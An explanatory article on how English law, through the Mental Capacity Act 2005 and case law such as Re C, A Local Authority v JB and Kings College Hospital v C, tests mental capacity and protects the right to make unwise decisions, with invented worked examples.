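# Functional tests of mental capacity and the legal right to make unwise decisions

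## How can the law decide who may make their own decisions?

Mental capacity is the ability, recognised in law, to make a particular decision at the time it needs to be made. An adult who has capacity may refuse an operation, give away a house or go back to live in an unsafe flat, and doctors and relatives have to accept it. When an adult lacks capacity, somebody else decides. Many legal systems now determine whether someone has capacity with a functional test, which looks at how the person makes a decision. The best-known version is in the Mental Capacity Act 2005 (the Act), which covers people aged 16 and over in England and Wales. Roughly, a person passes if they can understand the facts that bear on the decision, retain them, use or weigh them, and communicate a choice. The law presumes that every adult can do this, so anyone who doubts it has to show otherwise.

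### What depends on the answer

In the Court of Protection case *Wye Valley NHS Trust v Mr B* (2015), Mr Justice Jackson began from the rule that a capable adult has an absolute right to accept or refuse medical treatment, even if the decision is unwise. The patient does not have to explain it to anyone. A doctor who operates despite a refusal commits a criminal assault, even if the doctor's intentions are good.

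If a person lacks capacity, their refusal no longer settles the matter. Other people may decide for them, but the Act requires them to act in the person's best interests, which cover more than medical benefit. They must consider the person's past and present wishes, beliefs and values, and whether the person is likely to regain capacity, and must consult carers and relatives where practicable. Most of these decisions are made without a judge. A nurse who takes reasonable steps to check capacity, and reasonably believes that the patient lacks it and that the treatment is in the patient's best interests, has the same protection from liability as if the patient had consented, but is still liable for negligence. Disputed cases go to the Court of Protection, which rules on capacity and decides for people who lack it.

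Mr B, a 73-year-old man with a mental illness, refused to let surgeons amputate his foot. He lacked capacity, so the judge had to decide what was best for him, and gave great weight to what he wanted. The doctors would have had to sedate Mr B to overcome his resistance, and losing his foot would have been a lasting reminder that they had ignored him. The judge refused the hospital's request, as Stowe Family Law's *Court refuses lifesaving amputation for 73 year-old* (2015) reported. But the same court authorised surgery for LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and severe gangrene in her fingers and toes who had asked her doctors to wait, according to Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026). People who lack capacity may therefore still get what they want, but they don't have the final say.

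In *Ditching Decision-Making Capacity*, the philosophers Fogal and Schwan describe capacity in American medicine as a way to settle whose decision determines what happens. They also point out that the standard view awkwardly treats capacity as all or nothing, although understanding and reasoning come in degrees, so someone has to set a threshold.

### Three places to draw the line

The Law Commission's *Mentally Incapacitated Adults and Decision-Making* (1991), a consultation paper from the body that proposes law reform in England and Wales, sets out three approaches: status, outcome and function.

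Under a status approach, capacity depends on membership of a group, such as having a diagnosis or being under a certain age. The voting age is a status rule. Medieval wardship was another. Once a jury had found a landowner to be an "idiot" or a "lunatic", the Crown could take control of his person and his land, and in the case of an "idiot" it kept any profit left after paying for the landowner's upkeep. Status rules are predictable and easy to apply, and few people would want officials to test every 17-year-old on politics. But they can exclude people who are capable and include people who are not. In 1991, jury law barred anyone who regularly saw a doctor for a mental illness, however competent, but its list of exclusions did not cover a severely disabled person who lived in the community and needed no regular treatment.

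Fogal and Schwan cite a meta-analysis by Sessums and colleagues of patients' capacity to make treatment decisions, in which 20% of patients with mild cognitive impairment and 68% of patients with learning disabilities lacked capacity. A law that took treatment decisions away from everyone with either diagnosis would therefore be wrong about four in five people with mild cognitive impairment and nearly a third of those with learning disabilities.

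Under an outcome approach, capacity depends on whether the choice itself seems reasonable. Courts seldom admit to reasoning this way, so the examples are arguable. One possible example is *Re T* (1992), in which a woman signed a form refusing a blood transfusion under the influence of her mother, a Jehovah's Witness. The Court of Appeal held that the mother's pressure had made the refusal ineffective and allowed the doctors to give her blood. There was also doubt about whether the daughter knew she might die without it. *The Right to Choose* (1994), a commentary in the *Singapore Journal of Legal Studies*, accepts that the result was morally justifiable but suggests that the court preferred paternalism to autonomy in a borderline case.

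Under a functional approach, the assessor looks at how a person makes a particular decision. Ireland's Law Reform Commission gives the example of *Re Beaney*, in which a woman with advanced dementia had signed her house over to her daughter. The judge asked whether she had understood that she was giving the house away outright, and did not rely only on her diagnosis or on whether the gift was sensible. She had not understood this, so she lacked the capacity to make the gift.

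An invented case shows how much the verdicts can differ. Mrs Hale is 78 and has mild dementia. She fell on her stairs, broke her wrist and lay on the floor overnight. After two weeks in hospital she wants to go home, where she lives alone. The ward staff would like her to move into a care home.

On a status approach the diagnosis ends the discussion: she has dementia, so she cannot decide where to live. (If the law drew the group differently, and let every adult decide who was not a ward of court, she could. Nothing she says matters in either case.)

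On an outcome approach, the staff conclude that she cannot decide because they find her plan dangerous. If she had agreed to the care home, nobody would have doubted her capacity, even if she had thought it was a hotel and expected to leave on Sunday. The approach therefore overrides people who understand their decisions, and it fails to detect incapacity in people who agree with the staff.

Under a functional approach, somebody has to talk to her, and her answers can change the outcome even though her age, diagnosis and plan stay the same. Suppose she says that she may well fall again and might spend another night on the floor, but would rather risk it than live among strangers. She has capacity for this decision and she goes home. Suppose instead she insists that she didn't fall and that her husband, who died nine years ago, will help her up the stairs. She probably lacks capacity, and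 the staff must work out her best interests, which could still mean going home with visits from carers.

The functional approach is fairer to Mrs Hale, but it is slower, and assessors can easily make mistakes. The assessor has to decide how much she needs to understand. An assessor who fears she will fall again may judge her answers to be weaker than they are. She might also talk sensibly about wearing an alarm and then not wear it.

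### How the functional approach won

In 1977 three American researchers, Roth, Meisel and Lidz, published an analysis of tests of competency to consent to treatment. The Law Commission, which called it seminal, lists the five tests they distinguished:

- the patient expresses a choice
- the choice has a "reasonable" outcome
- the patient has "rational" reasons for it
- the patient is able to understand
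- the patient has actually understood

The test of a reasonable outcome is the same as the outcome approach, and the tests of understanding are early versions of the functional approach.

Roth and his colleagues were more worried about how doctors chose among the tests. Doctors would apply a lenient test to a patient who agreed to a promising treatment and a strict one to a patient who refused it, and so get the result they already wanted. Roth and his colleagues compared the search for a single correct test to the search for the Holy Grail, because judgments of competency reflect social attitudes as much as law or medicine. The Law Commission also thought that no single method of assessment was right, but it believed people could still broadly agree on which test to apply.

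The leading English case is *Re C*, which Mr Justice Thorpe decided in October 1993 and which was reported in 1994. C was 68 and had chronic paranoid schizophrenia. He had gone to prison for stabbing a woman he used to live with, and had then spent almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. In September 1993 he developed gangrene in his foot. The surgeon gave him at most a 15% chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee. C refused, saying he would "rather die with two feet than live with one". He agreed to a smaller operation to remove the dead tissue, which ended the immediate danger. But the hospital would not rule out amputating later, so C asked the High Court for an injunction.

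*The Right to Choose* reports that a psychiatrist from outside the hospital thought C's illness had reduced his capacity without removing it. C could take in and retain what the doctors told him, and although he had delusions of persecution, there was no sign that he blamed the people treating him for the state of his foot. He did not really believe that he might soon die, and the expert could not say whether this came from illness or from ordinary conviction. C's own psychiatrist firmly believed that he could not decide. Thorpe J preferred the outside expert's view, partly because nobody had told C's psychiatrist that the danger had receded. The judge thought that her expectation of C's death had influenced her assessment of his capacity, so she had apparently taken an outcome approach without noticing.

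Thorpe J found that C had understood and retained the information, that "in his own way" he believed it, and that he had made a clear choice. C won the injunction, which, according to the summary in 4PB's *Re C (Refusal of Medical Treatment)* (1993), barred this hospital and any other he might move to from amputating the leg without his written consent. He would have lost under a status approach, because he was a Broadmoor patient who, as the Law Reform Commission notes, also had delusions of being a doctor. He would probably have lost under an outcome approach too, although his refusal was less strange than it may seem. The surgeon testified that many of his patients had refused amputations, and that the operation itself carried a 15% risk of death.

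*Re C* was still one judge's ruling on unusual facts. *The Right to Choose* points out that in every other English case of this kind since 1989, the court had found that the patient could not decide. This shows how rarely a patient like C had won, but we can infer little from it about patients on ordinary wards. Cases reach a court only when someone has a strong reason to doubt the patient's capacity, and several of these were clear-cut.

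By then the Law Commission had begun its *Mental Incapacity* project, prompted by complaints from the Law Society and others and by the 1989 case *Re F*, which showed that English law had no procedure by which anyone, even a court, could make a medical decision for an adult who lacked capacity. The Commission gave its reasons for a functional test in its final report, *Mental Incapacity* (1995). It said, in a passage the Law Reform Commission later quoted, that the outcome approach "penalises individuality and demands conformity at the expense of personal autonomy". It thought the status approach was inconsistent with the aim of encouraging people to make every decision they can.

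Another advantage of the functional approach was that English judges already used it, at least in theory, for wills, marriages and contracts. The Commission had conceded in 1991 that the status and outcome approaches were probably common in everyday practice. According to the background notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the government published its proposals in 1999 and a draft Bill in 2003, and the Act followed two years later.

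The Act retains part of the status approach, because an inability to decide counts as a lack of capacity only if it results from an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The Essex Autonomy Project, a research group at the University of Essex, has defended the functional test but argued that this requirement discriminates against disabled people.

### One decision at one time

A functional test must specify the decision, because people can make some decisions and not others. Fogal and Schwan distinguish two reasons for this. First, decisions differ in content, so a patient may be able to reason about when to leave hospital but not about the overall aims of treatment. Second, circumstances change, so someone who is exhausted, rushed or distracted one night may fail to follow an explanation that they follow easily the next morning.

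Judges had reached the same view in older cases. In *Park v Park*, an elderly man married and made a will on the same day, and the court held that he had the capacity to marry but not to make the will. The *Mental Capacity Act 2005 Explanatory Notes* (2005) explain that capacity under the Act concerns a particular matter at a particular time, and that a person may lack capacity for one matter and have it for another. Mrs Hale may be unable to decide about going home now but still able to decide who visits her, and she may be able to decide about going home next month.

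Common law courts once presumed that a person who had been proved to lack capacity continued to lack it. The Court of Appeal rejected that presumption in *Masterman-Lister v Brutton & Co*. The case concerned a man who had suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident at 17, settled his claim seven years later, and afterwards argued that he had lacked the capacity to settle. To prove that his memory was poor, his side offered evidence that he had lost the valve of a pressure cooker and kept overstocking his freezer. The court thought this could happen to anyone. Lord Justice Chadwick said that imprudent decisions may be a reason to question a person's capacity but do not prove that the person lacks it.

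Taken literally, the rule would require doctors to reassess a patient in a coma repeatedly, and the Law Reform Commission accepted that a fresh test may be unnecessary where the incapacity is profound and lasting. The rule is harder to apply to money. The Master of the Court of Protection, its senior full-time judge at the time, thought the functional approach ideal for single transactions such as signing a contract or making a will, but doubted whether it suited the general management of a person's property. Managing property involves many small decisions over time, and an assessor can't be present for each one.

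## How does the test in the Mental Capacity Act work?

The first three sections of the Act set out the test. Section 1 lists the principles, including the rule that an unwise choice alone does not show incapacity. Under section 2, a person lacks capacity if they are unable, at the time, to make a decision about a matter because of an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. Section 3 defines "unable".

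In the UK Supreme Court's *A Local Authority v JB* (2021), now the leading case, Lord Stephens treated the definition in section 2 as the only test and everything in section 3 as an explanation of it. An assessor must first work out what the decision is, what the person needs to know to make it, and what help they might need. The assessor then asks whether the person can make the decision and, if not, whether an impairment is the reason.

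### Who has to prove what

To overturn the presumption of capacity, somebody must show on the balance of probabilities (that is, more likely than not) that the person lacks it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the person keeps the right to decide. However, the presumption does not justify ignoring a real doubt. Under the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, nobody can establish a lack of capacity merely by pointing to a person's age or appearance, or to a condition or behaviour that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions. For example, a social worker's note that reads only "Down's syndrome, cannot manage money" does not establish a lack of capacity.

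Carers and nurses who act on a reasonable belief that a person lacks capacity do not have to meet this standard, so the law can protect them even if a judge later finds that the person had capacity. The protection covers restraint only if they also reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent harm to the person, and if it is proportionate to how likely and serious that harm is. They generally cannot override an attorney or a court-appointed deputy who is acting within their authority.

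### Naming the decision

JB was a 38-year-old autistic man with brain damage from epilepsy, and he badly wanted a sexual partner. He knew how sex works, that it can lead to pregnancy or disease, and that he could refuse it. But he did not understand that a woman must consent throughout. He told a psychologist that once a woman had said yes, she could not change her mind halfway through.

The first judge defined the decision as whether to *consent to* sexual relations. She found that JB had capacity, because she thought he did not need to understand that the other person must consent. The Court of Appeal thought this definition did not fit a man who wanted to start sexual relations himself, so it redefined the decision as whether to *engage in* them. JB then had to understand that his partner must consent, and on the evidence he did not. The Supreme Court agreed. JB's understanding was the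 same in all three courts, and the result changed because the judges defined the decision differently.

JB's lawyers objected that the Act exists to protect the person being assessed, and that protecting women from JB was a matter for the criminal law. They also argued that the law of consent is complicated and that the court was setting people like JB up to fail. Lord Stephens replied that the foreseeable consequences of a decision include its consequences for other people. He also said that JB had to understand only that the other person must be able to consent and must in fact consent throughout, and did not need to know the law in detail.

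This matters a great deal to JB. Nobody can consent to sex on another adult's behalf, so if he lacks capacity, he can have no sexual relations at all. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court hands down landmark ruling on capacity to consent* reported that the court dismissed his appeal but sent the case back to the judge because the earlier hearings had not fully examined his understanding of consent. The court therefore did not finally decide whether he had capacity.

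An assessor who describes the decision carelessly can therefore determine the result unintentionally, for example by defining the decision too broadly. Lord Stephens accepted that courts will usually assess capacity for sexual relations in general, since a separate assessment for every possible partner would be impractical and intrusive. But he said the decision can concern one person, for example when one partner in a long relationship develops dementia. The risks of pregnancy or infection may then be irrelevant.

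The opposite mistake is to divide a person's life into tiny decisions. *Mental Capacity for Care Providers* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and colleagues, 2026), a guide by barristers who specialise in this area, points out that courts look at clusters such as care, residence and contact with other people, rather than making separate findings about brushing teeth and choosing dinner. Sometimes there is no decision to assess. If a care home has a door alarm but no plans to switch it on, staff have no reason to test whether a resident can agree to it. It also makes no sense to assess someone's "capacity to assault staff", because the problem is the person's behaviour, which staff should deal with through care planning.

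### What the person needs to know

Once the decision is clear, the assessor lists the relevant information, which must include the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding one way or the other, and of not deciding. The list should be short. Lord Stephens warned against expecting someone with an impairment to foresee more consequences, or to analyse them more finely, than other people making the same decision.

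Judges have listed what a person should know to make some common decisions. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Capacity Assessments Practice Guide* (2026), written mainly for social care staff, takes its list for decisions about where to live from the 2013 case *LBX v K, L and M*. The person should know, among other things, what sort of place each option is, who else would live there, what care they would get and whether they could still see family and friends. They need to know that somebody will have to pay rent, but not the details. The guide tells staff to adapt these lists to the person's circumstances and never to paste them into an assessment.

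The options put to the person must also be real. In *KK v STCC* (2012), a woman in a nursing home wanted to go back to her bungalow. The council had never worked out what support she could have there, and the judge held that this undermined the experts' assessment of her capacity. The experts should have asked her to choose between the nursing home and going home with all practicable support. If the ward staff ask Mrs Hale whether she would manage at home without help, when carers could visit four times a day, they will learn little about her capacity to make the decision she actually faces.

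### Helping before judging

Under the support principle, nobody counts as unable to decide until all practicable steps to help them have failed. According to the UK Supreme Court, a challenge to a person's capacity fails if the challengers cannot show that they met this condition of the test.

Help can be as simple as coming back in the morning when the person is more alert, bringing someone they trust, or finding an interpreter. In one case a social worker used pictures to find out whether someone knew the difference between living in a place and visiting it, with a bed standing for staying overnight. Other help takes months, such as the work JB's council paid a psychologist to do with him on consent and his attitudes to women. Some people first have to learn that they are allowed to decide things, because nobody has ever let them.

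Help counts towards capacity only up to a point. In *Calderdale Metropolitan Borough Council v LS* (2025), Mr Justice Cobb considered someone who could make decisions only within a continuous and more or less compulsory framework of supervision and restrictions. He said that such decisions lack the self-determination that capacity requires. This seems right for the extreme case, but many people with disabilities rely on steady support to make decisions that are plainly their own, and the judgment should not count against them.

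### The four abilities

If a person cannot do any one of the following four things, they are unable to make the decision.

The person must be able to **understand** the relevant information. It is enough if they can follow an explanation that suits them, in simple words, pictures or sign language, and they do not need the technical terms. A patient who says "they'll put me to sleep and cut out the bad bit, and I might not wake up" may understand an operation better than one who repeats the surgeon's phrases. If an assessor asks only "Do you understand?", a "yes" is little evidence that the person does.

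The person must be able to **retain** the information for long enough to make the decision, even if that is only a short time. Someone with dementia who can discuss a flu jab for ten minutes and reach a decision does not lose capacity just because they have forgotten the conversation by lunchtime.

The person must be able to use or weigh the information in making the decision. An illness can prevent someone from using facts they understand. For instance, a woman with severe anorexia may be able to explain that she will die without food, yet be unable to take this into account when deciding whether to eat. She doesn't have to give the risk as much weight as her doctor would, and courts and clinicians often disagree about where inability begins.

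**Communicate.** A person can communicate their decision by any method, including a blink or a squeeze of the hand. This part of the test is mainly for people who cannot convey a decision at all. *Mental Capacity Act / DoLS Codes of Practice Update* (Ruck Keene, Butler-Cole and Allen, 2025) reports that courts have also applied it to people who cannot express a stable preference, because the assessor cannot then know what they really want. The paper distinguishes them from people who could state a preference but are unwilling to.

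If a person will not talk to the assessor, the assessor should try a different approach or ask someone else to try, but can still reach a conclusion from care records, observation and the views of those who know the person well.

### Why the cause matters

If the person can make the decision, the assessment ends there, whatever their diagnosis. If they cannot, the assessor considers whether an impairment of the mind or brain is the cause. The impairment can be temporary, such as concussion or delirium. Lord Stephens required a "clear causative nexus" between the impairment and the inability, so it is not enough for a person to have both.

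The Court of Appeal had insisted on this in *PC v City of York* (2013). PC, a woman with significant learning disabilities, had married NC in 2006 while he was serving 13 years in prison for serious sexual offences. NC had always denied his guilt, and PC believed him and thought his previous wives had framed him, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *PC & NC v City of York Council* (2013). They wanted to live together after his release. Nobody disputed that he would then pose a serious risk to her, although there was no evidence that she had ever come to serious harm.

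The council went to court before his release. According to the law publisher ICLR's summary, the judge first held that PC lacked capacity to decide whether to live with her husband, but that it would be best for her to live with him under a scheme of monitoring or support. The Court of Appeal overturned the finding on capacity. PC could not weigh the danger from NC because she refused to believe that he was guilty, but the evidence did not show that her learning disability was the reason, and a wife with no disability might refuse just as stubbornly. The court also worried that assessors who start from the impairment will be too quick to blame it for whatever they find next.

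This demanding standard can leave someone like PC exposed to a danger she may not be able to judge. Loyalty and a learning disability can lead a person to the same choice, and no test reliably separates their effects. But a looser standard would let officials attribute almost any bad decision to a diagnosis, which would bring back much of the status approach. The words "because of" support the Court of Appeal's reading.

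### An out-of-date Code

Anyone acting in a professional capacity under the Act must have regard to its 2007 Code of Practice. The Code wrongly puts the impairment question first of the two. In *MacPherson v Sunderland City Council* (2024), the Court of Appeal said that this directly contradicts *JB* and that every assessment should follow the Supreme Court. The Code is also too narrow after *JB* because it mentions only the consequences of a decision for the person who makes it.

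In 2022 the government consulted on a new draft that had the order right, but never took it forward. In October 2025 it promised another consultation in the first half of 2026, mainly about safeguards for people whose care deprives them of their liberty, and said the responses would inform a final Code (press release in *Update on LPS and revised Code*). A month later, in a parliamentary answer headed *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, the justice minister Baroness Levitt said only that the consultation would take place in 2026.

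The 2007 Code is probably still in force, since Mental Capacity Law and Policy, a specialist blog that covers such changes closely, showed no sign of a new one in mid-November 2026. Professionals should depart from the 2007 Code where later court decisions have superseded it, and Ruck Keene and colleagues publish an unofficial list of the passages to ignore.

Under their more recent guidance for care providers, staff should make a formal record when a specific decision is needed, there is a reasonable basis for doubting that the person can make it, and the decision is significant enough to be worth documenting. They don't need a form for decisions about breakfast or television. The record should set out the decision, the information staff gave and how they explained it, what the person said or did, and the conclusion.

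### A worked example

Kieran is 34 and has a learning disability. He has £2,400 in savings and wants to spend most of it on a holiday in Spain next May. Six weeks ago he made friends with Lee at a snooker club. Lee has asked to borrow £2,000 to repair his van and says he will pay it back by Christmas. Kieran's support worker is worried and asks a social worker to see him.

The social worker decides that the question is whether Kieran can decide to lend Lee £2,000. It is narrower than whether he can manage his money, and the answers could differ. No court has laid down a list of relevant information for financial decisions, so she writes her own:

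- The £2,000 would leave Kieran's account.
- Lee is supposed to pay it back but might not, and Kieran might never recover it.
- Without it, Kieran could not afford Spain and would have £400 left.
- He can say no or offer less, though Lee might be annoyed.

She tells Kieran that she is there to find out whether he can make this decision, and explains each point using his bank statement. The practice guide from Mental Capacity Law and Policy advises staff not to treat their questions as an exam, and to fill in any gaps in the person's knowledge as they go. It also recommends starting questions with words like "what" and "how", because "why" can sound like an accusation. The table gives two versions of the conversation.

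| Question | Answers that pass | Answers that fail |
|---|---|---|
| What has Lee asked you for? | "Two grand for his van. I get it back by Christmas." | "Money for his van." |
| What happens to your savings if you say yes? | "They go down to four hundred." | "Nothing. They're savings, they stay in the bank." |
| What happens about Spain if he doesn't pay you back? | "I can't go. I'd be gutted." | "I'm going in May. I've got my savings." |
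| How sure are you that he'll pay? | "Not very. But he sat with me all night in A&E." | "He'll pay. He's my mate." |
| What else could you say to him? | "No. Or he can have five hundred. He'd be in a mood." | "I don't know." |
| What do you want to do? | "Lend it to him." | "Lend it to him." |

In the first version, Kieran has capacity. He knows what he could lose, and he weighs it against what Lee did for him. The social worker may think the loan is foolish and can tell him so, but it's his money. It doesn't matter that he has never heard of the small claims court, because few people think about it when they lend money to a friend.

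In the second version, some of Kieran's weak answers prove little about his capacity. Many capable people trust their friends too much, and he may say "I don't know" just because he is nervous. The problem is his belief that he can lend the money and still have it.

The social worker has to try again, because Kieran may only need a better explanation. She lays out 24 toy £100 notes and asks him to give Lee his share. Kieran moves 20 across the table and correctly says that four are left. But a few minutes later, when she asks how he will pay for Spain, he points to the 20 he gave away. She comes back the next morning with his sister, who explains the loan again using a holiday brochure, and the same thing happens. He cannot remember the main consequence of the loan long enough to use it in deciding. The social worker concludes that he is probably unable to make this decision.

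She then looks for the cause. Kieran's sister says that he has always had this difficulty with larger sums, long before he met Lee, and an old psychologist's report describes it as part of his learning disability. This is good evidence that the disability causes the difficulty. If Lee had told Kieran that the bank tops up savings accounts, and Kieran had dropped the idea once somebody corrected him, he would have been misinformed but would have capacity. If he understood everything but was frightened of Lee, he would need protection from Lee, though fear of another person is not an impairment of the mind or brain.

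The finding covers only this loan. Kieran can still see Lee and buy him lunch. It also doesn't allow the support worker to take over his bank account, because the protection for carers who act on a reasonable belief covers care and treatment and gives them no general control over anyone's money. Someone with legal authority over his finances, such as a deputy, or the Court of Protection would have to decide about the loan in his best interests, taking into account that he wants to help his friend.

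## What does the right to make an unwise decision protect?

Section 1(4) of the Act forbids anyone to treat a person as unable to make a decision "merely because he makes an unwise decision". Someone who chooses badly may still lack capacity. Kieran wanted to make the same loan in both versions of his conversation with the social worker, but he could follow what would happen to his savings in only one of them.

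### What "merely" leaves open

The word "merely" means that a person's unwise choice can still raise doubt about their capacity. The *Mental Capacity Act Code of Practice* says it might do so when the person repeatedly makes unwise decisions that expose them to serious harm or exploitation, or makes a single decision that is obviously irrational or out of character. Neither proves a lack of capacity, but both are reasons to find out whether the person has become ill, is giving in to pressure or needs more information.

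In one of the Code's examples, Mr Garvey wants to go travelling for months. His psychiatric nurse fears that his mental health will suffer without continuous treatment. He understands the risk and thinks a break will do him good, so the decision is his. In another, a door-to-door salesman sells Cyril, an elderly man with early dementia, almost £300 worth of fish. Cyril likes fish and has bought it this way before, but only in small amounts, and he used to be careful with money. His daughter investigates and finds that he has overpaid his cleaner several times and made other payments he cannot account for. She then uses a power of attorney he made earlier to take over his chequebook.

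Mr Garvey may be taking the bigger risk, but Cyril's behaviour has changed, so his fish purchase is worth asking about. When assessors treat a strange choice as evidence of incapacity, they should compare it with the person's own earlier life, not with what they would do themselves. Even then it is weak evidence, since people also change for good reasons. The Code's example reaches its conclusion too quickly, because nobody talks to Cyril to find out whether he could manage his money with some help.

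### Why protect bad choices?

One argument for the rule is that people usually know more about their own lives than officials do. Another is that people value different things. According to the government's notes to the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, someone with the necessary ability may make "irrational or eccentric decisions" that others would not judge to be in that person's best interests. An assessor has no neutral scale for deciding how many years of safety a person should give up to live at home.

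Another argument is that assessors tend to err towards safety. KK, whose council had never worked out what support she could have in her bungalow, was 82 and had Parkinson's disease, vascular dementia and paralysis down her left side. According to 39 Essex Chambers' *CC v KK & STCC* (2012), the independent psychiatrist and all the professionals thought she lacked the capacity to decide where to live. They relied partly on the 1,097 calls she had made to an emergency lifeline between January and July 2011, and on her failure to eat and drink properly.

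Mr Justice Baker heard KK give evidence and disagreed with all of them. Calling an emergency line in the middle of the night because she needed to talk to someone did not show that she couldn't decide where to live. She had chosen to skip some visits to the bungalow in bad weather, which suggested she could weigh things up. She also said that if she fell over and died on the floor, "then I die on the floor". The judge took this as a sign that she had considered the danger, and he thought most people in her position would probably feel the same.

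He warned against the "protection imperative", a phrase from an earlier child protection case. Professionals and judges may feel drawn towards the safer outcome and so decide that a person lacks capacity when they really mean that the person should care more about safety. But he also warned judges not to be swayed by sympathy for someone who wants to go home.

Troke (2024), in *A Practical Guide to the Law of Deprivation of Liberty*, suggests that people drawn to caring work may find it especially hard to let someone do a thing they think harmful. In 2014 a House of Lords committee found that paternalism and aversion to risk were obstructing the unwise-decision rule, according to Research in Practice (2021). Nobody has shown from this how often assessors err towards safety, but their incentives point that way. A death at home may lead to an inquiry, and years of unhappiness in a care home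 usually don't. (A service short of staff has the opposite incentive, and may use the rule as an excuse for doing nothing.)

These arguments assume that the choice reflects what the person knows and values. They are much weaker if the person has the facts wrong, or if an illness has produced the preference. A man who refuses antibiotics because of a delusion that they are poison may value his health as much as his doctor does. Assessors cannot identify such cases from the unwise-decision rule alone, so they still have to apply the rest of the test.

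### Reasons that others find shallow

In November 2015 the Court of Protection had to decide whether a woman known as C could refuse dialysis. In *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v. C and V*, Mr Justice MacDonald (2015) recorded her family's account of an impulsive and self-centred life. She had married four times, spent her husbands' money recklessly and left when it ran out. After a breast cancer diagnosis at 49, she refused a drug because it made her fat. Then a long relationship ended, and she lost her business and her home. In September 2015 she tried to kill herself with an overdose, which damaged her liver and kidneys.

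C needed dialysis for four hours, three times a week. Her liver consultant thought there was an 85 to 95% chance that her kidneys would recover, but a less than 20% chance if they had not recovered within three months. Without dialysis she would probably die within ten days. She refused to continue. She didn't want to be old or poor, and she thought she had lost her "sparkle" for good.

Two psychiatrists from the hospital believed that C could not use or weigh her prognosis, because she kept dismissing it. MacDonald checked the medical records and found that her doctors had been less consistently hopeful than the psychiatrists assumed. On 3 November C insisted that the time for recovery had passed, a day after a doctor had told her that nobody could predict how long recovery would take or how complete it would be. On other occasions she accepted that she might get better and said that she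 didn't want to.

The judge concluded that C had considered her prognosis and given it no weight, which a person with capacity may do. He was concerned that one of the psychiatrists had set the standard too high by looking for a "balanced, nuanced, used and weighed position". He said that others might find her decision unreasonable or even immoral, but that this was not evidence of incapacity.

It is hard to tell a patient who gives a fact no weight from one who cannot weigh it, because both may say the same things. In C's case there was other evidence: she was in pain and exhausted, and she consistently feared spending the rest of her life on dialysis, which few people would call a shallow reason. Her daughters, who supported her right to refuse, said the decision fitted the values she had always held, so her history of reckless choices helped to show that she had capacity. The Code treats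 repeated unwise decisions as a cause for concern, but a lifelong pattern can also suggest that the latest choice is the person's own.

MacDonald called the case finely balanced and accepted that others could reasonably interpret the evidence differently. C had died by April 2016, according to the case summary *Kings College Hospital NHS Foundation Trust v C and Another* (2022). Her death would have made any mistake about her capacity irreversible, and that risk is one reason some people would raise the standard for dangerous choices.

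### The same standard for everyone

Many people without disabilities choose their partners badly, and W, a 32-year-old woman with a learning disability, wanted the same freedom to do so. In 2014 she had married a man without telling her family. A court later found that the marriage was forced and that she had suffered abuse, including rape. In 2016 the court held that she lacked the capacity to have sexual relations or to marry.

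From 2021 a specialist nurse taught W about sex and relationships. By 2025 everyone agreed that W understood the relevant information, including that she could say no, but they disagreed about whether she could use her knowledge that she could refuse. Her social worker thought she could not. W had shoplifted because a friend told her to, although she knew it was wrong. The same friend had once urged her to have sex with an older man for money, and W felt unable to leave the café until one of the men told the friend to let her go. A psychiatrist thought that W could make the decision but might struggle to act on it under even slight pressure from someone else.

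In *W, Re* (2025), Judge Farquhar accepted the psychiatrist's view and found that W had the capacity both to have sexual relations and to marry. The council argued that she would be unable to refuse a man who did not respect her. The judge thought that support could deal with most of this risk. Nobody could help her in time if she slept with someone she had just met, but people with full capacity rarely assess the risks of such encounters either, so demanding that W do so would hold her to a higher standard.

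This is a good answer to anyone who thinks W is too careless, but a weaker one to the social worker, who feared that W would be unable to refuse. The ruling addresses that fear mainly through practical safeguards. W had agreed to tell her housing provider whom she was visiting, share her phone's location and introduce new people to the provider. Everyone also accepted that she lacked the capacity to decide whom to have contact with, so the council could make those decisions in her best interests. Her right to choose a partner unwisely is therefore largely limited to people whom others have allowed her to meet.

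In marriage cases, judges have applied the unwise-decision rule by refusing to assess the prospective spouse. Local Government Lawyer's *Court of Protection considers correct legal test* reports a November 2025 case about an elderly woman with dementia, in which Mr Justice Trowell held that if she understood what marriage is, the court should not evaluate the man she wanted to marry. The court has since set a new test for capacity to marry, according to Irwin Mitchell's *A Local Authority v AC (Consent to Marriage)* (2026), so the earlier rulings may not be a reliable guide to later cases.

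### Refusing, taking risks and asking for help

The right to make unwise decisions requires other people to leave a person with capacity alone, but it does not oblige them to help her carry out her choices. Suppose that Mrs Hale has capacity. If she refuses the care home, the hospital may not move her there. Back at home, nobody may stop her going up and down the stairs in loose slippers, though she has to obey the same laws as her neighbours. But if she asks her GP for strong sleeping tablets, which would make another fall more likely, the GP can refuse.

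Many decisions combine a refusal with a request for support. KK wanted to leave her nursing home, but she could not live in her bungalow without carers visiting four times a day. Once the judge had found that she had capacity, nobody could keep her in the nursing home on the ground that she was unable to decide. The finding did not settle how much care the council had to pay for.

The leading case on this difference is about Leslie Burke, a 45-year-old man with a degenerative brain condition. He would eventually be unable to swallow, but would probably keep his mental capacity until close to death. He feared that doctors would decide his life was no longer worth living and stop feeding him by tube. According to Dyer (2005), in *Court rules in favour of GMC's guidance on withholding treatment*, Mr Justice Munby ruled in his favour in 2004, in terms so broad that doctors feared having to give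 futile or harmful treatment to any patient who demanded it.

In *Burke, R (on the application of) v General Medical Council & Ors*, the Court of Appeal judges Phillips, Waller and Wall (2005) set that ruling aside. They kept the right to refuse treatment, but held that a patient's autonomy does not include a general right to insist on a particular treatment. The doctor decides which treatments would benefit the patient and explains their risks and benefits. The patient can then accept one or refuse them all, even for irrational reasons or no reason. If the patient asks for a different treatment, the doctor will discuss it. A doctor who thinks it is not clinically justified does not have to provide it, but should offer to arrange a second opinion.

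Burke did not need a right to demand treatment. Once a hospital accepts a patient, its staff have a duty to take reasonable steps to keep that patient alive. Burke's wish to be fed would reinforce this duty but not create it. Phillips and colleagues added that a doctor who stopped life-prolonging treatment to end the life of a capable patient who wanted to live would have no defence to a charge of murder. They thought a real conflict could arise only in the last stage of life, when tube feeding may no longer prolong life and may hasten death.

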